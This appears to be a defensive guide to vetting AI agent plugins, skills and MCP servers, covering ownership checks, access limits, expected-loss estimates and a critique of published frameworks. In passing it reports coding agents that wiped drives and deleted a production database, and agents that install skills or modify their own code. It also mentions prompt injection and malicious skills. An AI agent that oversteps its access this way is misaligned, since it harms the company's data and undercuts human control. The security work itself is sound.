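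A name isn't enough to identify a plugin. As *Skills registry threat models* (2026) explains, several registries let a publisher rename a skill, merge it with another or transfer it to a new owner. The installed skill's owner, source repository and declared capabilities can then change at the next update. Two skills can also end up with the same name on disk, so one overwrites the other. The reviewer should therefore identify a skill by the content hash of its folder, and an npm package by its version and lock file.

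A remote server's code is hidden, so the reviewer records the operator, the domain and the current tool list, and assumes the operator may keep everything the agent sends.

To find the least access the plugin needs, the reviewer runs it on test data with the narrowest token, folder and network access that might work. If something fails, the reviewer adds one permission at a time. The reviewer bases the rest of the review on this level of access, and so reconsiders the decision if there is a later request for more.

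### Minimum conditions

| Access after limits | Refuse the plugin unless |
|---|---|
| No private data and no network | The reviewer knows the exact version and finds no confirmed malware from the publisher |
| Private data, but no power to send messages, spend money or change important systems | The reviewer also knows who controls the releases, has matched the package to its source code, and finds no serious open flaw that an attacker could reach |
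| Power to send messages, spend money or change important systems | Someone at the company has also read the code and will read every update, and a person approves each action that nobody can undo |

An unanswered question counts as a failed condition, because otherwise a publisher who reveals nothing would do better than one who admits a problem. But the company can sometimes meet a condition through its own work. If a package has no provenance, for example, an employee can build it from the public source code and compare the result with the copy on npm.

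The reviewer should also refuse a plugin that would leave the agent with all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out), unless the company can restrict where the data may go.

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a nonprofit software security foundation, proposes a skill format with a similar scale, with four tiers from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive). However, the skill's author chooses the tier, and an attacker would choose L0. *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained*, by the security company Adversa AI, advises treating the tier as an untrusted claim. A company should assign its own tier based on the access it actually grants the skill.

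### Why a total score is unsafe

Adding up points for each kind of evidence lets a good result on one kind cancel a disqualifying result on another, even though a total looks more precise than a list of conditions. Suppose a company awards up to 20 points for each of five kinds of evidence and admits any plugin with at least 70. The points below are invented.

| Evidence | Plugin A | Plugin B |
|---|---|---|
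| Stars | 20 | 2 |
| Recent activity | 20 | 14 |
| Fix time | 16 | 13 |
| Scan results | 19 | 16 |
| Known owner | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 65 |

The company would admit plugin A without knowing who controls it, and would reject plugin B, whose owner it has identified, mainly because B is unpopular. A fifth of the available points came from stars, which are weak evidence of whether code is safe.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If an unknown owner should always mean refusal, ownership has to be worth more than 30 of the 100 points, so that perfect results everywhere else add up to less than 70. Every other decisive condition, such as a serious open flaw, would also need more than 30 points, and at most three conditions can be worth that much. A total can still help a company choose which plugins to review first, since a mistake there only wastes time.

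### Expected loss

Plugins that meet the minimum conditions still differ in risk. A reviewer can compare them, or compare two ways of running the same plugin, by estimating the expected loss over a year:

expected loss = chance of a compromise or exploited flaw × loss given the access granted

The chance depends largely on the maintainer, and the loss depends largely on access.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the email plugin saves a company $10,000 a year in working time. The reviewer thinks the annual chance of a compromise or exploited flaw is either 1% or 5%, has no idea which, and so uses 3%. An attack would cost $500,000 if the plugin has full access to the mailbox and runs under the employee's own account, but $40,000 if it can only read mail and save drafts, and runs in a container.

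| Access | Expected loss at 1% | At 3% | At 5% | Yearly benefit minus expected loss at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | −5,000 |
| Limited | 400 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 8,800 |

With full access, the company should refuse the plugin, because the expected loss is greater than the benefit. More research on the maintainer could change that. If the reviewer learned for certain which chance was right, the company would admit the plugin at 1%, for a net benefit of 5,000, and refuse it at 5%. Since the two are equally likely, perfect research would be worth 2,500 a year on average.

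Limiting access is worth 8,800 a year, minus the cost of setting up the container. It also makes further research unnecessary in this example, because the company would now admit the plugin at either 1% or 5%. Even without that limit, real research would be worth less than 2,500, because evidence about a maintainer is never conclusive.

The result would differ for a plugin whose task is itself dangerous. A payment plugin has to be able to make payments, so limits can reduce the possible loss only partly, and the choice of maintainer matters more. The formula also treats a 3% chance of losing 500,000 as equal to a certain loss of 15,000. A small company that couldn't survive the larger loss should set a maximum it will risk, regardless of the average loss.

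Some evidence from real incidents also favors limiting access first. Adversa AI cataloged nine publicly documented incidents with AI coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, including wiped drives and a deleted production database. None involved a malicious skill, and in every case a legitimate tool had too much access or too little containment. Nine incidents are a small sample, and Adversa AI sells security services for agents. Malicious skills have done more harm to users of general-purpose agents, as in the ClawHavoc campaign.

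### Who decides and what to record

The employee who wants a plugin knows the task best but also has the most reason to overlook problems. For plugins that reach private data, it makes sense for that employee to describe the task, a reviewer to gather the evidence, and whoever is responsible for the data to decide. The employee can decide alone if the plugin has no access to private data or the network. Someone working alone has to fill every role, and should write down the minimum conditions for admitting a plugin before finding one they like.

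The agent shouldn't decide which plugins to admit. Pirch and colleagues note that agents like OpenClaw can install skills from a marketplace themselves, or even modify their own code. A company can prevent this by making the plugin folder read-only for the agent's account and installing plugins only from an internal repository.

For each installed skill, OWASP recommends recording the name, version, hash, installation date, installer and latest scan status. These details help a company find a bad plugin quickly, but they don't explain why anyone trusted it. The record should also include:

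- the task and the access granted
- the evidence for each minimum condition, with its date
- what the reviewer couldn't find out
- who made the decision, and who is responsible for the plugin now
- the date or event that ends the admission

Unknowns are worth recording because a later reviewer might otherwise assume that someone had checked them. Having a current owner also matters because people leave. For example, OWASP describes an orphaned skill that keeps running with the credentials of a developer who has left the company.

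### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to use version 1.3.0 of the email plugin to sort mail and draft replies. The plugin has one maintainer, who is active. It has had two advisories, and the maintainer fixed the vulnerabilities in 10 and 45 days. Users who follow the setup guide give the plugin full access to the mailbox, and the releases have no signed provenance. The company uses Microsoft's mail service.

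The reviewer saves the package's hash and lock file, then tries the plugin with a permission that covers reading and drafting but not sending, and finds that it works. That permission also lets the plugin edit and delete messages, so the company makes sure it can restore deleted mail. The company also runs the plugin in a container that can reach only the mail service, and does not run it in the same agent session as any plugin that could send data.

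These limits don't prevent every leak. Malicious code could contain a login for the attacker's own account at the same mail service and copy messages there, and the firewall would allow the traffic because it goes to an approved address. So the company has to assume that a malicious release could expose the whole mailbox. It decides to start with the shared address for general inquiries and leave out the finance director's mail.

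The plugin now has access to private data but can't send anything, so the conditions in the middle row of the table apply. The maintainer's GitHub account shows years of public work, and npm's records show that the same person published every release. An employee builds the package from the public source code and finds that it matches the copy on npm, which makes up for the missing provenance. Version 1.3.0 fixes both flaws, and the reviewer finds no others.

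Because there are only two past repairs to average, the calculation includes the imaginary 64-day repair, which gives an average fix time of (10 + 45 + 64) ÷ 3 ≈ 40 days. That is too long to leave a serious flaw exposed, so the company plans to turn the plugin off when the next serious flaw appears. Because the plugin has only one maintainer, the company also names an employee who could repair the code.

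The company admits version 1.3.0 with limits, for one mailbox and six months. It would have refused to admit the plugin with the access specified in its setup guide.

Now suppose instead that an unidentified account published version 1.3.0, and the maintainer doesn't answer questions about it. The activity, fix times and source code are the same as before, so a total score might hardly change. But the reviewer no longer knows who controls the releases, so the company refuses the plugin. The container isn't enough to make the plugin acceptable, because the plugin has to read the mail to do its job. Going back to version 1.2.0, which the maintainer published, would reintroduce the second flaw if 1.3.0 fixed it.

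The refusal can be temporary. If the maintainer replies a week later that the account belongs to a new colleague, and the project's public history supports this, the reviewer can return to the original decision. In the meantime, the company can test the plugin on a mailbox of invented messages.

### What published frameworks ask

Several organizations and research teams have published ways to assess plugins or software in general. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) calculates a risk score from the weaknesses in a server's code. OWASP's list covers skills, and the Model Context Protocol project publishes security rules for apps and servers. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, outlined a framework for judging whether open-source software is trustworthy.

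| Approach | What it asks about maintainers | Tests of its results |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Nothing | Scores for 222 servers, with no comparison to actual attacks |
| OWASP | How old the signing key and account are, how the account behaves, and whether it has links to known attackers | Examples of real attacks, but apparently no test of whether the advice prevents them |
| Model Context Protocol | Whether the publisher controls the account or domain | Apparently none |
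| CISA | How many people contribute, whether ownership has changed unexpectedly, and how the project handles account security, code review and vulnerability reports | Apparently none |

Kumar and colleagues ran automated analysis tools on 222 MCP servers written in Python, all with more than 100 stars. They found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%) and rated about two-thirds of those as high or very high risk. They start from the formula risk = likelihood × impact, taken from a 2002 guide by the US standards agency NIST. The formula has the same structure as expected loss, but the values come from public catalogs that describe each type of weakness in general. Two servers with the same type of weakness therefore get the same value for it, even if only one is open to the internet.

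Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may differ from the real risk. One of their examples is the weakness behind many prompt injection attacks, in which a server uses its own access on an attacker's behalf. This weakness scores only 5 out of 100, although the damage depends heavily on what the server can reach.

Another problem is that the formula for combining weaknesses can make a server look safer when it has more of them. The overall score, before rescaling, is the root mean square of the individual scores (an average that gives extra weight to high values) multiplied by log₁₀(N + 1), where N is the number of weaknesses found. A server with one weakness of the most serious type, which scores 100, gets 100 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 30. If the server also had 99 weaknesses that score 5 each, the root mean square would fall to about 11 and the multiplier would rise to about 2, for a total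 of about 22.

OWASP asks much more about the publisher, but some of its advice is too strict to follow literally. In its June 2026 draft, it tells users to reject all unsigned skills, which would exclude the email plugin in the example. A signature also shows only that someone with a certain key approved the file. In OWASP's sample code, the installer receives the public key as an input alongside the skill. If an attacker supplies both, the check passes, so the company has to get the key from a source it already trusts. Pandey and colleagues also point out that several of OWASP's measures assume a skill comes with a list of permissions to inspect, though few skills do.

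OWASP published version 1.0 in August. According to Adversa AI, whose researchers helped review it, this version has no severity ratings, which will wait for a separate scoring system due at the end of 2026. The June draft had rated every risk from medium to critical. OWASP offers a ten-question online assessment, but OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool* describes the results as "for educational purposes" and also recommends a professional review.

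The official MCP guidance deals mainly with how software should handle tokens, network requests and consent. Delimarsky proposed the consent rule for installation commands in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (2025). The rule prevents a link from installing a server unnoticed, but it doesn't help the user judge who wrote the server.

CISA's questions come closest to covering the evidence a plugin reviewer needs, but they are about open-source software in general and omit the text a plugin gives the model. US guidance specific to agents was still at an early stage in 2026. According to OWASP, the government's first formal request for information on agent security closed in March.

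A company could reasonably take its questions about maintainers from CISA, its inventory from OWASP and its technical settings from the MCP guidance. A programmer can use the MCP-in-SoS findings to see where to look in the code, but the company shouldn't use the overall score to decide whether to admit a plugin.

### Whether individual review can scale

Nobody can investigate the people behind every plugin in a large marketplace. It might seem better to have marketplaces check each publisher once for everyone, or to isolate every plugin so that its maintainer no longer matters.

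Marketplaces can compare accounts, scan every upload and withdraw malware for all users at once, but the official MCP Registry doesn't promise to. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation", and the registry deliberately keeps servers with security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's *Registry aggregators* explains how other services that reuse the registry's listings can add user ratings, download counts and scan results.

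Even strict marketplaces would miss some risks. *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, an article by the security company Mend, argues that when one marketplace blocks a skill, attackers can publish it on another. It recommends that companies check skills in their own code repositories, where they already review software changes. Mend sells tools for this, but the argument is sound. Marketplace operators also can't know whether a company will give a plugin access to a test folder or to the company's customer database.

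Automated checks can cover whole registries, but people still have to interpret the results. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a tool that compares what a skill claims to do with its code and instructions, and reports that most skills deviate from their declared behavior. Refusing every skill that deviates would leave users with few to choose from. For VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), an AI model marked 1,408 projects as likely malicious. Manual checks of some of these found demonstrations by security researchers and small examples that merely lacked basic protections.

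Isolation is the stronger alternative because it limits the damage a plugin can do, whoever maintains it. Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-established operating system techniques could prevent many of the vulnerabilities in agents. But they found that several existing protections failed in the four agents they examined, including one designed for security and another that runs an agent inside a protective wrapper. Running these agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Isolation also can't stop a plugin from seeing the data it needs to do its job, such as the mail that an email plugin reads.

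Reviewing plugins individually is manageable if a company isolates them first and investigates maintainers only when the remaining access is dangerous. The company only has to review the plugins it uses, and one review can serve every employee. Suppose it uses 20 plugins, and 15 of them need no private data. If each of those took 15 minutes to review and each of the other five took four hours, the first round would take about 24 hours. Updates would add more work, mostly on the same five plugins.

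A company with hundreds of plugins can scan them all and have people read a sample, as Pandey and colleagues did in their study. Reviewers read every file in 140 skills, chosen at random from those the scanner had marked as harmless, and found no missed threats. At 95% confidence, the scanner had wrongly cleared at most about 2.1% of that group. Pandey and colleagues also let the system raise most warnings automatically but required a person to approve any reduction, which is a sensible rule for companies too.

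Most individual users won't do any of this. They can get much of the benefit by using plugins that the service's own website links to and running any others in a container without private data. If an unofficial plugin needs their mail or passwords and they have no time to check who maintains it, they should do without it.
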